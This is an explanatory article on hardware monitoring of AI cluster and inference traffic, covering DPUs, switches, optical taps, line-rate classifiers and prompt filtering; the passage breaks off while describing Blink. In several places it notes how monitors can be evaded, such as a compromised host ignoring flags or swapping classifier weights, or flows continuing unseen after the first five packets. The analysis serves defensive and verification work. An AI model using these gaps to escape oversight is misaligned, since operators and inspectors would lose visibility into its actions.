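# Hardware-level monitoring of AI accelerator and inference traffic

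## The networks of an AI cluster and the points where they can be watched

Large AI models run on clusters of hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, which exchange data over several networks at once. Hardware-level monitoring means observing, filtering or recording that data with devices on its path, such as network cards, switches and optical splitters, instead of with software on the machines that run the model. Operators already use some forms of it to keep intruders out and isolate customers from one another. Using it to let an outsider check what a data centre is doing is newer, and most of that work is still at the proposal stage.

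An AI server contains two kinds of processor. Accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), do the model's arithmetic. The host, meaning the main processor and its operating system, loads programs, schedules work and handles ordinary input and output. A network card (NIC) moves data between the network and the server's memory. Some servers have a more capable network card called a data processing unit (DPU), or "SmartNIC" in many papers. It has its own processor cores, memory and operating system, so it can run security software separately from the host. The PCI Express (PCIe) bus connects these parts inside the server. Several tenants, meaning customers or teams whose workloads share hardware or a network, may use the same cluster.

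Ordinary security software runs on the host, so an intruder who takes control of the operating system can switch it off or feed it false data. Much of the data that accelerators exchange also never passes through the operating system, so this software can't monitor it. Host-independent monitoring uses hardware that keeps working, and that nobody can alter from the host, even after an intruder has taken control of the host.

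Monitoring has three aims: security against intruders, separation of tenants, and evidence for an outside inspector. Each aim requires the monitor to withstand a different party. An operator guarding against intruders trusts all its own equipment except the hijacked host. An operator separating tenants may have rented out whole servers, in which case a legitimate customer controls the host. An inspector checking compliance with, for example, an international agreement has to suspect the operator itself, and even a DPU that is secure against the host provides little evidence if the operator holds its passwords. For that case, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that both sides vet the monitoring devices. The devices would log a random sample of the data passing between chips, and the inspector would compare the log with what the operator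 had declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues caution that many of the technologies involved do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attack.

### A prompt's journey

When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the request crosses the internet encrypted to a gateway that the provider controls, which decrypts it. The gateway is often at a distant edge site rather than in the data centre, according to nacicankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (last updated April 2026). The request then enters the data centre over one of a few fibres, passes through switches to a server's network card, and reaches host memory.

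The host's software then splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), decides when to admit the request, groups it with others into a batch and launches the computation on the accelerator. That computation has two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores its intermediate results in the KV cache. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, reading the cache at every step. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic and decode needs a lot of memory bandwidth, so they interfere with each other on the same machine. *Lynx* (2026) describes the current remedy, which is to run them on different machines.

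The KV cache then has to move from the prefill machines to the decode machines. *SmartGen* (2026) gives the example of Mooncake, a serving system that has a separate cluster for each stage, joined by fast network cards. Ganjihal (2026), in *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference*, calculates a transfer of 1.3 GB per request for a model with 70 billion parameters. *Lynx* uses a cache of 23.5 GB, which takes about two seconds to send at 100 gigabits a second (Gb/s) and over half a second at 400 Gb/s. The prompt that produced this cache arrived as plain text, at roughly four bytes a token.

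After each decode step, control returns to the host, which updates the batch and dispatches the next step. The server converts the new token to text, wraps it in a small message and sends it back out the way the prompt came in. In *Blink*, Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues (2026) showed how tightly this loop depends on the host. They served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU while running a file-compression program on the same server's main processor. The compression program did not use the GPU, but at its heaviest setting output fell from 7,475 tokens a second to 1,961.

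In ordinary serving, the host handles every prompt and answer in readable form, so whoever controls the host can read or change them. In Blink, which Siavashi and colleagues built to avoid the slowdown, a DPU receives the request and places the input directly in GPU memory, while a program that runs permanently on the GPU takes over batching and scheduling. This design also moves the natural place to inspect a prompt from the host to the DPU.

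### A gradient's journey

Training produces a different kind of traffic. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each accelerator or group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. Each copy calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how that parameter should change. Before the next update, the copies must combine their gradients, in an operation called AllReduce, so that they all make the same change.

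The payload is easy to estimate: the number of parameters times the bytes per number. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, arrive at about 256 MB for a model the size of the early GPT-2, and a model with a thousand times the parameters needs a thousand times as much. What the network carries depends on the method as well. If each of *p* accelerators sent its whole gradient, of size *M*, to all the others, each would send (*p* − 1) × *M*. The common alternative arranges them in a ring and cuts the gradient into *p* chunks. The chunks travel round once while each accelerator adds its own values, then round again to distribute the totals, and each accelerator sends only

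2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*.

In a ring all-reduce of 256 MB across eight accelerators, each accelerator sends 448 MB, instead of the 1,792 MB it would send if it copied its data to every other accelerator. Each one sends repeatedly to the same neighbour, which makes the traffic pattern recognisable.

In an ordinary network connection, the operating system handles the data on both machines, often copying it several times, and this work becomes a bottleneck at hundreds of gigabits a second. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets network cards read and write another machine's memory without passing the data through the operating system. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) describes the mechanism, which works roughly as follows for a write.

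1. The program on each machine registers a region of memory with its network card. The card may now use that region, and registration yields a remote key, a number that another machine must present to gain access.
2. Each side creates a queue pair, consisting of a send queue and a receive queue, and the two sides connect their queue pairs.
3. The receiver tells the sender the address of a free buffer and its remote key.
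4. The sender's program puts an order in its send queue. The order names the operation, the local data, the remote address and key, and the size. The program then "rings the doorbell", which means it writes to a register on the card that the card has made available in the program's own memory space.
5. The card fetches the data and transmits it. The card at the other end checks the key and writes the data into memory, and the sender's card posts a notice of completion.

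The operating system helps with the first two steps, which belong to the control plane, the part of a system that sets up rules and connections. The operating system takes no part in the data plane, where the bytes move, so a firewall inside it has no packets to examine. For a plain write, no software on the receiving machine needs to act while the data arrives.

With GPUDirect RDMA, the network card reads and writes GPU memory directly, so the payload skips the host's memory too. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes the full path as GPU memory, PCIe, network card, network, network card, PCIe, GPU memory.

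The host usually still has to start each transfer. In *Demystifying NCCL*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyzed the library that most NVIDIA clusters use for such exchanges. In the version they studied, the GPU copies a chunk of gradient, at most 512 KiB in the mode for large messages, into a registered buffer. The receiving side sends a short "clear to send" message with an address and a remote key. A helper thread on the sender's host then posts the RDMA write, and a final write signals that the chunk is complete. The receiving GPU adds the chunk to its own and passes the result along the ring. The data passes through host memory only when the network card and the GPU do not share a PCIe switch, or for some small, urgent messages. *GPU-Initiated Communication* (2026) describes newer arrangements in which the GPU starts the transfer itself, without the host.

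### Four kinds of traffic

In most designs, the traffic in an AI cluster runs over separate networks. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a guide for cloud companies, distinguishes a network for tenants and storage, a network that connects racks of GPUs, the company's own NVLink connections inside a rack, and a small management network. For monitoring, it helps to treat storage as a separate category.

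| Traffic | What it carries | Typical links |
|---|---|---|
| North-south | Prompts, responses, administrators' logins, diagnostics | Ethernet, out through the edge of the building |
| Storage | Training data, model weights on loading, checkpoints (saved states of a training run) | Ethernet or InfiniBand, sometimes on switches that also carry north-south traffic |
| Scale-out | Gradients, activations passed between servers, KV caches | InfiniBand, or RDMA over Ethernet (RoCE), through network cards |
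| Scale-up | Activations exchanged within a single layer of the model | NVLink and similar, without an ordinary network card |

Sources differ on where to draw the line between north-south and east-west traffic. Avesani and colleagues count storage as north-south because it lies outside the training cluster, while nacicankaya counts it as east-west, the usual term for traffic inside a data centre. The wall of the building is the more useful boundary for tracking what gets in and out. By that definition, everything in the table except the top row is east-west.

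Activations are the intermediate values that a model passes from one layer to the next. When several accelerators split a single layer, they must combine activations several times per layer, which is why scale-up links exist. In the GPT-2-sized example from Avesani and colleagues, eight GPUs combine about 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. With the ring method, each GPU would have to send about 59 gigabytes a second. Ganjihal puts an InfiniBand link between servers at 50 gigabytes a second and NVLink at 900 to 1,800. Engineers therefore keep this traffic inside the server or rack, where a monitor on the network card can't capture it.

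The management network is easy to overlook because it carries little traffic. NVIDIA's (2025) reference design for clusters of GB200 racks includes an in-band and an out-of-band management network alongside the compute and storage fabrics. Administrators configure the whole data centre through the out-of-band network, so a monitoring scheme that omits it leaves a route into the cluster unwatched, even if it covers every other network.

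### How much there is to watch

Far more traffic moves inside the building than crosses its edge, and this difference affects nearly every design choice in hardware-level monitoring. The research note by nacicankaya calculates both volumes for one "scalable unit", a standard block of 32 servers with eight Hopper-generation GPUs each, or 256 GPUs in total.

The north-south figure starts from rates that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its own service: 14,800 output tokens a second from each eight-GPU server that does decoding. If 26 of the 32 servers decode and the other six do prefill, the unit produces about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token leaves in a message of its own. A sample in OpenAI's streaming format that delivers the single word "Hello" is 228 characters long, which the note rounds up to 250 bytes:

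385,000 tokens/s × 250 bytes × 8 bits ≈ 0.77 Gb/s.

Incoming prompts add less than 2 MB a second. A cheap 10 Gb/s network card could handle the lot.

For scale-out traffic to other units, the note multiplies the switch ports:

8 switches × 64 ports × 400 Gb/s = 204.8 terabits a second (Tb/s).

That is about 266,000 times as much, but it compares estimated traffic with installed capacity. The 0.77 Gb/s is the estimate for a unit that only serves a language model, at full load. The 204.8 Tb/s is capacity counted in both directions, and it assumes that the buyer has fitted enough switches for every GPU to exchange data with other units at full speed. Training alternates between computing and sending, so its average traffic is well below the peak. Avesani and colleagues, citing work on Meta's clusters, describe bursts that last milliseconds. Even if the links were idle nine-tenths of the time,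 the ratio would still exceed 25,000 to one. A monitor that must work at line rate also has to handle the bursts, processing every packet at the full speed of the link without dropping or delaying any.

The smaller number is less certain. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per H100 server, 1.5 times DeepSeek's rate, which would bring the total to about 1.2 Gb/s. For a newer chip, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports a peak of 15,868 tokens a second per GPU. If all 256 GPUs reached that rate and every token were output (the count may include input), the unit would send about 8 Gb/s.

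A bigger uncertainty is how much traffic there is besides chat responses. The note describes its figure as "minimum traffic for maximum inference use" and leaves out remote logins, diagnostics and bulk file transfers. Its author could find no public data on the real mix at a data centre's edge. If the figure were a hundred times too low, an error the note allows for at one point, the unit's traffic would be 77 Gb/s, still less than a thousandth of the scale-out capacity. Most of the estimated 0.77 Gb/s is overhead. A token's number fits in two to four bytes, so the answers themselves would need only 6 to 12 Mb/s, which makes stolen output harder to detect by its volume.

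The storage network falls in between. The same unit has 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s, a theoretical total of 25.6 Tb/s, but they carry little traffic most of the time. nacicankaya infers peaks of about 40 gigabytes a second and an average of about 3 from DeepSeek's documentation of its file system.

### Where a monitor can sit

Working outward from the chip, there are five places to put one.

A monitor in the accelerator package could capture the most traffic, including what the chip reads from its memory and what it exchanges with its neighbours, with all the scale-up traffic. The package is also the hardest place to add a monitor. Baker and colleagues point out that these connections run at terabytes a second, that NVLink is proprietary, and that manufacturers package the memory together with the chip. In practice, inspectors can use only the monitoring that the manufacturer has built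 in, which is of little use if they don't trust the manufacturer.

At the network card, speeds drop to around 100 gigabytes a second and the specifications are more open. A monitor there can observe every packet that enters or leaves through the card and identify its queue pair, which makes this the best place to tell one tenant's traffic from another's. However, a server usually has several cards, and a monitor on one misses traffic that goes through the others or between GPUs over NVLink. The standard counters are also too coarse for this kind of monitoring. Baydamirli and Unat note that vendors' tools report totals for the card without tying them to a particular GPU or program. Their own tool recovers each individual transfer by intercepting software calls on the host, so it helps engineers find bottlenecks but can't be relied on if the host is hostile.

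A switch gathers the traffic of many servers in one place and lies outside all of them. Operators commonly collect flow records from it, which *LLMPrism* (2025) lists as start time, source, destination, the switches involved, size and duration. Although these records don't include the content of the traffic, *LLMPrism* uses them to reconstruct the timeline of a training job and find out why it is slow, without any access to the job itself. This is possible because training traffic is so regular, and an attacker could presumably use the same method. Where the cluster uses the current version of RoCE, standard tools can often capture whole packets as well. A switch's records don't cover data that two servers exchange through a lower switch.

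On an optical fibre, a passive tap diverts a small part of the light to a second receiver. It copies every bit and changes the live signal only by dimming it slightly, and no software on the host or the switch can turn it off. The copy is raw, so someone has to work out which bits are headers, which are payload, and which tensor (block of numbers) the payload belongs to. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing everything from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. Copper cables, the most common kind inside racks, cannot be split this way. As with switches, the traffic a tap can capture depends on how high in the network it is placed. Google's TPU pods can hold more than 9,000 accelerators, and nacicankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one without any gradients crossing a tap at the pod's boundary.

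The prompts, answers, commands and uploads that cross the edge of the building make up the least traffic in the cluster but carry the most meaning per byte. The same research note argues that perfect capture there would make every other tap unnecessary, because all instructions have to come in and all results have to go out. But perfect capture would require the observer to cover every cable and radio link that leaves the site, understand everything that passes, and rule out messages hidden inside innocent-looking traffic. A monitor at the edge also can't directly observe the work done inside. If the training data is already there, a run of several weeks can begin with one short command, and that command may be all the monitor records as long as the finished weights stay in the building.

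## Inspecting packets at the full speed of the link

A device that handles every packet on a link has only as long for each one as the packet takes to arrive. If it needs longer on average, packets pile up in its buffer until the buffer overflows. The time depends on the length of the packet, *L* bytes, and the speed of the link, *R* bits a second:

*t* = 8 × *L* / *R*.

The large packets that carry gradients and KV caches hold up to 4,096 bytes of payload each, and headers and checksums bring the total to about 4,178 bytes. Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues (2026), in *SCENIC*, calculate that such a packet takes 167 nanoseconds (ns) at 200 Gb/s. At 400 Gb/s the time halves:

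8 × 4,178 / (400 × 10⁹) ≈ 84 ns,

which is about 12 million packets a second. The smallest Ethernet packet has 64 bytes, and the start signal and the gap before the next packet take up the time of another 20:

8 × 84 / (400 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 ns,

or 595 million packets a second.

Most AI traffic by volume is closer to the 84 ns case. But acknowledgements and control messages are short, and an attacker can send short packets to try to overload a monitor, so a security device has to handle both cases.

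A 3 GHz processor core completes about 250 clock cycles in the 84 ns between large packets and five in the 1.7 ns between small ones. A single read from main memory can take the whole 84 ns, and memory access on a network card can be slower still. *Employ SmartNICs' Data Path Accelerators for Ordered Key-Value Stores* (2026) reports nearly 500 ns for one memory access by the small cores on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, the DPU that researchers have measured most. Six large packets or about 300 small ones would arrive in that time.

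Adding cores helps up to a point. If sixteen cores took turns, each would have 1.3 microseconds (µs) per large packet, or roughly one clock cycle per byte of payload. Each core would have 27 ns per packet for the smallest packets.

Network hardware solves this problem with a pipeline. Designers split the work into short stages, each with its own circuit, so that one circuit can read the headers of a new packet while the next is still looking up the previous packet. A packet's latency, the time it spends inside the device, may be hundreds of nanoseconds. It can exceed the time budget without harm because only the interval at which the pipeline accepts new packets has to fit. Ramhorst and colleagues run their circuits at 391 MHz, which gives them about 65 clock cycles per large packet at 200 Gb/s, and each packet takes a fixed number of cycles. They consider processor cores on the card effectively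 ruled out for processing every packet at that speed.

### Flow tables

Most fast network devices, from switches to DPUs, process a packet in four steps.

1. The parser picks fields out of the headers, such as the addresses, the ports, the protocol and, for RDMA, the number of the queue pair.
2. The hardware uses some of these fields as a key and looks it up in a table. Packets with the same key form a flow, which is roughly one conversation between two programs.
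3. The matching table entry contains a rule, and the hardware applies it. The rule may be to count the packet, limit the flow's speed, drop the packet or copy it to a processor.
4. The device forwards the packet, unless the rule was to drop it.

In a match-action pipeline, software on a slow processor sets each rule once, in advance, and the hardware can then apply it millions of times a second.

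BlueField-3 has such a pipeline in its embedded switch, which filters and forwards at 400 Gb/s. *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts its capacity at up to 8 million flow rules. Each rule needs about 16 table entries of 64 bytes, so a full table would take up roughly 8 GB. The same table also holds the rules for ordinary forwarding, access control, tenant isolation and traffic statistics, so a monitor's rules reduce the space available for these.

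The bigger restriction is on what a rule can do. The embedded switch can measure the rate of a flow and count packets, but it can't update a more complicated record with each packet, so it can count the packets going to one machine but not how many different machines sent them. It matches only shallow header fields and doesn't examine the payload. A flow table can therefore enforce a list of machines that may communicate with each other and record how much they send, but it can't distinguish a gradient from a stolen copy of the model's weights if both travel between the same two machines.

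### On the data path and beside it

For anything more complicated, the packet has to go to a processor, and a DPU has several. *XenoFlow* (2025) distinguishes on-path processors, which handle every packet on its normal route through the card, from off-path processors, which receive only the packets that hardware on the route forwards to them. The table gives the figures for BlueField-3 that Chang and colleagues collected from earlier studies and their own measurements.

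| Processor | Position | What it can run | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded switch | On the path | Match, measure rates, count | 400 Gb/s |
| Data-path accelerator (256 slow hardware threads) | On the path | Any program | 200 Gb/s if the data fit in a 1.5 MB cache, otherwise 8 Gb/s |
| 16 Arm cores running Linux | Beside the path | Any program | 610 Gb/s |
| Host processor | Across the PCIe bus | Any program | 1,560 Gb/s |

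A processor on the packet path can still be slow. The connection from the embedded switch to the data-path accelerator is the narrowest on the card. It carries 44 Gb/s when the accelerator keeps packets in its own memory, and reaches line rate only when the accelerator uses the Arm cores' memory instead. These details come from benchmarks because NVIDIA publishes little about the internals. According to *XenoFlow*, NVIDIA's documentation gives the number of packet-processing cores in the main pipeline as "64–128" without describing what they can do.

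The Arm cores are easier to program and individually more powerful. They can also use special-purpose circuits elsewhere on the card. *TurboRetry* (2026) measured about 4 million operations a second and a latency below 2 µs when one Arm core used the encryption engine. This is fast for a general-purpose core, but only a third of the rate at which large packets arrive on a 400 Gb/s link.

Chang and colleagues recommend "sifting", in which the switch does a simple check on every packet and passes on only the few that need more work. Their example is a detector for attacks in which many machines flood one victim. The switch measures the traffic to each protected address. If an address receives too much, the switch sends its packets to the data-path accelerator, which first sorts the senders into eight groups and then, for the most suspicious addresses, estimates the number of different senders.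 In their model of the card, run on a recorded attack of 30.6 million packets, the switch handled 99.99% of the packets without passing them on.

The same model shows how quickly the spare capacity can disappear. Each packet that leaves the switch requires the accelerator to read and update about 168 bytes of records. If all 595 million packets a second did so, the accelerator would need a memory bandwidth of

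595 × 10⁶ × 168 × 8 ≈ 800 Gb/s.

It has 200 Gb/s of bandwidth, so it can handle a quarter of the packets. If the records outgrow the cache, the bandwidth falls to 8 Gb/s and it can handle only 1% of them. In the example, the records exactly filled the cache, which all programs on the card share, so a second program could be enough to cause the drop. Chang and colleagues have not yet checked these predictions against a real card.

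In *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs*, Wahlgren, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that bundles small messages from scientific applications and routes them between servers, and ran it on a BlueField-3 DPU with eight Arm cores and a 100 Gb/s link. To find the bottleneck, they ran the routing program on seven cores and a competing program on the eighth. Keeping the link between the DPU and the host busy made no significant difference, but keeping the DPU's memory busy slowed the application by 17%.

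Wahlgren and colleagues then measured how much data the cores loaded from main memory. The DPU's cores loaded 153 GiB, about 625 times the 249 MiB loaded by an Intel server processor doing the same routing. Intel's processors let a network card put arriving data straight into the processor's cache, whereas on BlueField-3 the data appear to go to main memory first, and the cores must fetch them from there. An earlier study had concluded that the previous BlueField model could also put arriving data straight into the cache. Wahlgren and colleagues think this was a mistake, because the processor in that test never read the data it received.

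The 17% applies to routing and shouldn't be taken as a forecast for a security monitor. The memory traffic is more relevant, since an inspection program also has to read what arrives. Writing a full 400 Gb/s stream to memory and reading it back once would take 800 Gb/s, more than the 610 Gb/s in the table, before the program had processed any of the data. A newer card may not solve this. NVIDIA has announced that BlueField-4 will use its Grace processor. When Wahlgren and colleagues tested a Grace system with a separate network card, cache misses amounted to 48% of the data received, compared with 30% on BlueField-3 and almost none on the Intel system.

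General-purpose cores therefore receive only part of the traffic. One option is to send them the first packets of every flow, which often reveal which application is in use. Even when a connection is encrypted, its opening handshake contains useful clues, as *Line-Rate Cybersecurity*, by Deri and Cardigliano, describes. Once the software has classified a flow, it can leave the remaining packets to the hardware. The company ipoque does this with long flows such as video and file transfers, according to the DPDK project, which maintains widely used software for fast packet processing.

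The other option is to sample packets at random. If the hardware copies one large packet in a thousand, the cores receive a manageable 12,000 a second. Sampling is good at catching bulk transfers. The 1.3 GB KV cache in Ganjihal's example fills about 317,000 packets, so about 317 would be in the sample. But sampling would miss a ten-packet command 99% of the time.

### A network card that reads every payload

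Reading the whole payload at the full speed of the link requires purpose-built circuits. The most complete published example is RoCE BALBOA (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025), an open-source RDMA network card from the same ETH Zurich research group as SCENIC. The group built it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, because commercial cards are closed products that outsiders can't modify. Heer and colleagues repeat this complaint in the version they presented at the OSDI systems conference in July 2026.

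Data move through BALBOA in blocks of 512 bits, or 64 bytes, with one block per clock cycle at 250 MHz:

512 bits × 250 × 10⁶ per second = 128 Gb/s.

The link runs at 100 Gb/s, so the design has some room for overhead. When a packet arrives, successive stages strip and check the IP, UDP and RDMA headers. The RDMA stage uses the packet's queue pair number to look up the card's record of that connection. One table holds the address of the machine at the other end, another the next packet's expected sequence number, and a third the position within a message that spans several packets. By default the tables have room for 500 queue pairs. If the sequence number is wrong, the card can drop the packet. Otherwise it separates the payload from the instruction that gives its destination in memory and passes both on.

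These tables exist to make RDMA work, but a monitor could also use them because they let the hardware treat each connection separately. BALBOA also includes a packet sniffer that copies traffic in both directions at the full 100 Gb/s without slowing it. The sniffer saves the copies in files that standard analysis tools can open, and at full load it would produce 25 gigabytes of data a second. Users can restrict the capture to one protocol or leave out the payloads.

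The payload inspector is a small neural network next to the main pipeline. Heer and colleagues trained it to tell compiled malware from three common kinds of data: CSV tables, PNG images and text files. They wanted to detect malware sent over RDMA, whose built-in protections are weak. An intruder who hijacks a connection could write a malicious program directly into another machine's memory, where the operating system's checks don't apply. The network's weights can take only three values, which keeps the circuits small. The inspector occupies 4.2% of the chip's logic, slightly more than the 3.4% that the whole RDMA design needs.

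The inspector receives a copy of every incoming payload while the main pipeline processes the headers. Its latency is 44 ns for a 64-byte block, less than the time the packet spends in the main pipeline, so the packet doesn't have to wait for the result. If the inspector had to finish each block before accepting the next, it would handle only 512 bits every 44 ns, or less than 12 Gb/s. Heer and colleagues measured no loss of throughput with the inspector switched on, so about eleven blocks must be passing through it at once, with one entering every 4 ns.

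The inspector detected 97.83% of packets that contained only malware, and 89.35% when the malware was part of a larger message.

These are good results for a component that doesn't slow the link, but the test was narrow. The first limit is that it used a 100 Gb/s link. Reaching 400 Gb/s with blocks of the same size would require a 781 MHz clock, twice the speed of the circuits in SCENIC. Alternatively, the clock could run at 250 MHz with blocks at least 1,600 bits wide. But a 400 Gb/s link can carry 595 million small packets a second, which is more than two per clock cycle at that speed, so the circuits would have to handle several packets at a time. Ramhorst and colleagues have since brought the group's RDMA design to 200 Gb/s on a newer FPGA.

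The inspector also detects only one kind of threat. Most of the traffic between AI servers consists of long lists of numbers, such as gradients, activations and weights, which look like neither text files nor images. Heer and colleagues did not train the network on such data, so nobody knows how often it would misclassify a gradient as a program. It would not detect stolen weights, and it could not judge a prompt, because that requires the whole text and the inspector reads only 64 bytes at a time. If the sender has encrypted the payload, the inspector can't recognise its contents.

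When the inspector finds something, BALBOA attaches a flag to the packet's write instruction but doesn't block the packet. The flag can interrupt the software on the host, and the user decides how to respond, for example by running a slower, more thorough scan. This is reasonable if the host is uncompromised and the threat comes from the network, but an intruder who already controls the host can ignore the flag.

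### False alarms

Heer and colleagues mention that the inspector sometimes flags harmless packets, but they don't report how often. On a fast link this number can matter more than the detection rate. Suppose it is 0.1%, which would be respectable for many classifiers. A 400 Gb/s link full of large packets would then produce

12,000,000 × 0.001 = 12,000 false alarms a second,

or about a billion a day. If an intruder sent a malicious program of 1 MB during that day, it would fill some 245 packets, and an inspector as good as BALBOA's would flag about 240 of them. No one would find those 240 among a billion others. To bring the false alarms down to one a day, the inspector could afford a mistake on only one packet in a trillion.

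The monitor could wait for several flagged packets in a row on the same queue pair before raising an alarm. If mistakes were independent, three in a row would happen by chance once in a billion packets, or about a thousand times a day. But they are unlikely to be independent, because if one packet from a harmless file looks like machine code, the next one probably does too.

Letting the hardware drop flagged packets would avoid relying on the compromised host, but it would make each false alarm more damaging. The sender of an RDMA message keeps retransmitting a packet until the other side acknowledges it. If the card dropped a harmless packet, it would presumably drop each retransmission too, until the connection failed and the training job crashed.

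Classifying whole flows instead of single packets cuts the number of decisions. With 2,000 new flows a second, a 0.1% error rate produces two false alarms a second. That is still more than a person could investigate, though other software could check them.

### Classifiers on the card's cores and in the GPU

*Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (Lin, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents Nepco, a flow classifier that runs on the Arm cores of a BlueField-3. Nepco collects the first five packets of a flow, keeps the first 128 bytes of each and blanks out the addresses and ports, so that the model can't memorise which machines were malicious in its training data. A neural network then assigns the flow to a category, such as a family of malware or a type of application. As soon as the fifth packet arrives, another core installs a rule in the card's hardware, without waiting for the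 classification, so that the rest of the flow bypasses the Arm cores.

This trick lets sixteen slow cores keep up with a fast link. In a test with artificial traffic that reached 165 Gb/s and 19.8 million packets a second, Nepco took 2.2 to 2.5 milliseconds to classify a flow once it had the five packets. Collecting those packets took about 70 milliseconds on average, because packets in ordinary internet flows arrive with pauses between them. On the same card, three earlier models of the same type took almost 0.8 seconds per flow with only five new flows a second, and fell far behind at 500. A classifier based on a large language model didn't fit into the card's 32 GB of memory.

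The card is now limited by the number of new flows rather than the number of packets. Thirteen cores run the neural network, each handling one flow at a time, and each flow takes about 2.4 milliseconds, so the card can classify at most about 5,400 new flows a second. Lin and colleagues tested it up to 5,000. They consider 2,000 a normal load, based on figures that Meta published in 2015 and the growth of internet traffic since then. Other researchers treat 60,000 a second as typical of a cloud.

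Nepco's accuracy depends on the task. Lin and colleagues report macro F1, a score that penalises both missed and false detections, averages over all categories and has a maximum of 1. Nepco scored 0.99 at distinguishing ten kinds of encrypted proxy, 0.83 at identifying attacks on medical devices and 0.70 at recognising 17 applications. Deliberately disguising the traffic can also reduce its accuracy. When the researchers randomised the 5% of bytes that mattered most to the model, its score on one dataset fell by half, but training it on traffic altered in this way recovered most of the loss.

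For an AI cluster, the main weakness is the assumption that the first five packets represent the rest. An RDMA connection between two training servers can stay open for the whole run, and whatever it carries after the fifth packet never reaches the classifier. The classification result also arrives late for blocking, because a 400 Gb/s link can carry 115 MB in 2.3 milliseconds. The hardware rule drops the later packets of every flow, harmless or not, which makes sense on a card that receives a copy of the traffic, but a card in the live path would have to let them through.

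*FENIX*, by Gao, Li and colleagues, splits the work between a programmable switch, which extracts the features of each flow, and an FPGA, which runs the neural network. The switch is much faster than the FPGA, so it has to limit how many features it sends.

*Toward Intelligent Networks via AI-Aware GPU-Native Packet Processing* (Mirnajafizadeh, Hu and Jang, 2026) describes AGP, a system that does all the packet processing on a GPU. When traffic is analysed on a GPU, the host usually collects packets in batches and starts a new computation for each batch, and this back-and-forth causes much of the delay. In AGP, the network card writes packets directly into GPU memory, and a program that runs permanently on the GPU picks them up, updates the statistics for each flow and passes them to a small neural network that detects intrusions.

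On a 100 Gb/s link with an NVIDIA A100, AGP reached line rate for packets of 512 bytes or more. With 64-byte packets it handled 66.6 million a second, against a theoretical maximum of 148.8 million, a shortfall Mirnajafizadeh and colleagues attribute to the indirect route between the card and the GPU in their server. The median time from the packet that triggers a classification to the result was 19.5 µs under full load, compared with 155 µs when the host processed the packets and 212 µs when the packets went straight to the GPU but the host still started each computation. AGP classified 5.3 million flows a second, about a thousand times Nepco's maximum, but the two are not equivalent because AGP's model uses statistics about a flow while Nepco's uses the bytes.

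Mirnajafizadeh and colleagues note that AGP uses only about 2% of the GPU's threads. But those threads are spread over as many as 32 of the chip's 108 processors, so AGP could interfere with an AI model on the same GPU more than the 2% figure suggests. Control of the program matters more for security. The host doesn't handle packets, but it sets up the queues, launches the program, and carries out any policy change made in response to a detection. It can also replace the neural network's weights while the system is running. An intruder who controls the host could use this access to swap in a model that never raises an alarm.

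## Filtering prompts and responses before they reach the model or the user

Packet filters and flow classifiers work with headers, sizes and a few bytes of content, but a prompt filter has to judge what a text means. For example, it has to recognize when a user wants help building a weapon, or when a document contains hidden instructions to the model, an attack called prompt injection.

### From packets to text

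Before a filter can judge a prompt, it has to turn packets back into text.

1. It puts the packets of a connection in order and waits for any that are missing.
2. It decrypts the data. Web traffic uses the encryption protocol TLS, which divides the stream into records of up to 16 KB. The code that reveals tampering comes at the end of each record, so the filter needs the whole record before it can trust any of it.
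3. It separates the requests, because in newer versions of HTTP one connection can carry pieces of several requests in turn.
4. It parses the body of the request, usually written in the JSON format, and extracts the messages. JSON allows a letter to appear either directly or as a numeric code, so a search of the raw bytes for a forbidden word isn't reliable.

The chat prompts in Siavashi and colleagues' first measurements averaged 1,019 tokens, or about 4 KB of text. Such a prompt fills three ordinary internet packets, which could cross a 400 Gb/s link in about 90 ns. A word can be split across two packets, and the prompt's meaning may depend on all three, so the filter has to keep a buffer for every open connection.

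The filter can only sit where it can read the decrypted traffic. In the current version of TLS, the two ends of a connection agree on fresh keys for each session, so a device that only copies the traffic can't decrypt it, even if it has the provider's long-term private key. The filter has to be one end of the session or get the session keys from one of the ends.

In an ordinary serving system, prompts and responses are readable as text at the gateway that ends the TLS session and on the host. If the gateway forwards requests unencrypted, every device between the gateway and the host can read them too. GPU memory holds the text as token IDs, which anyone with the model's tokeniser can convert back.

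The gateway is a convenient place for a filter because all users' requests pass through it, but it may not have the whole prompt. Applications often add instructions, search results or documents after the request has passed the gateway, so a filter there would miss a malicious instruction in one of those documents. The complete prompt exists only where software assembles it, usually on the host. A filter on the host can check all of the text, but it is useless once an intruder controls the host.

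### Blink: serving without the host

Blink, which Siavashi and colleagues published in April 2026, takes the host out of this path. Before the service starts, the host loads the model and records its computation as several hundred CUDA graphs, which are fixed sequences of operations that the GPU can replay. Each graph suits a different combination of batch size and text length. Requests then go through the following steps without the host.

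1. A web server on the DPU's Arm cores receives the request, and the DPU converts the text to tokens.
2. The DPU picks a free slot in a table of 4,096 slots in GPU memory.
3. It writes the tokens to GPU memory by RDMA and marks the slot as waiting.
4. A scheduling program that runs permanently on the GPU checks all the slots, which takes 1 to 5 µs. It claims the new prompt and launches the graph that fits it best.
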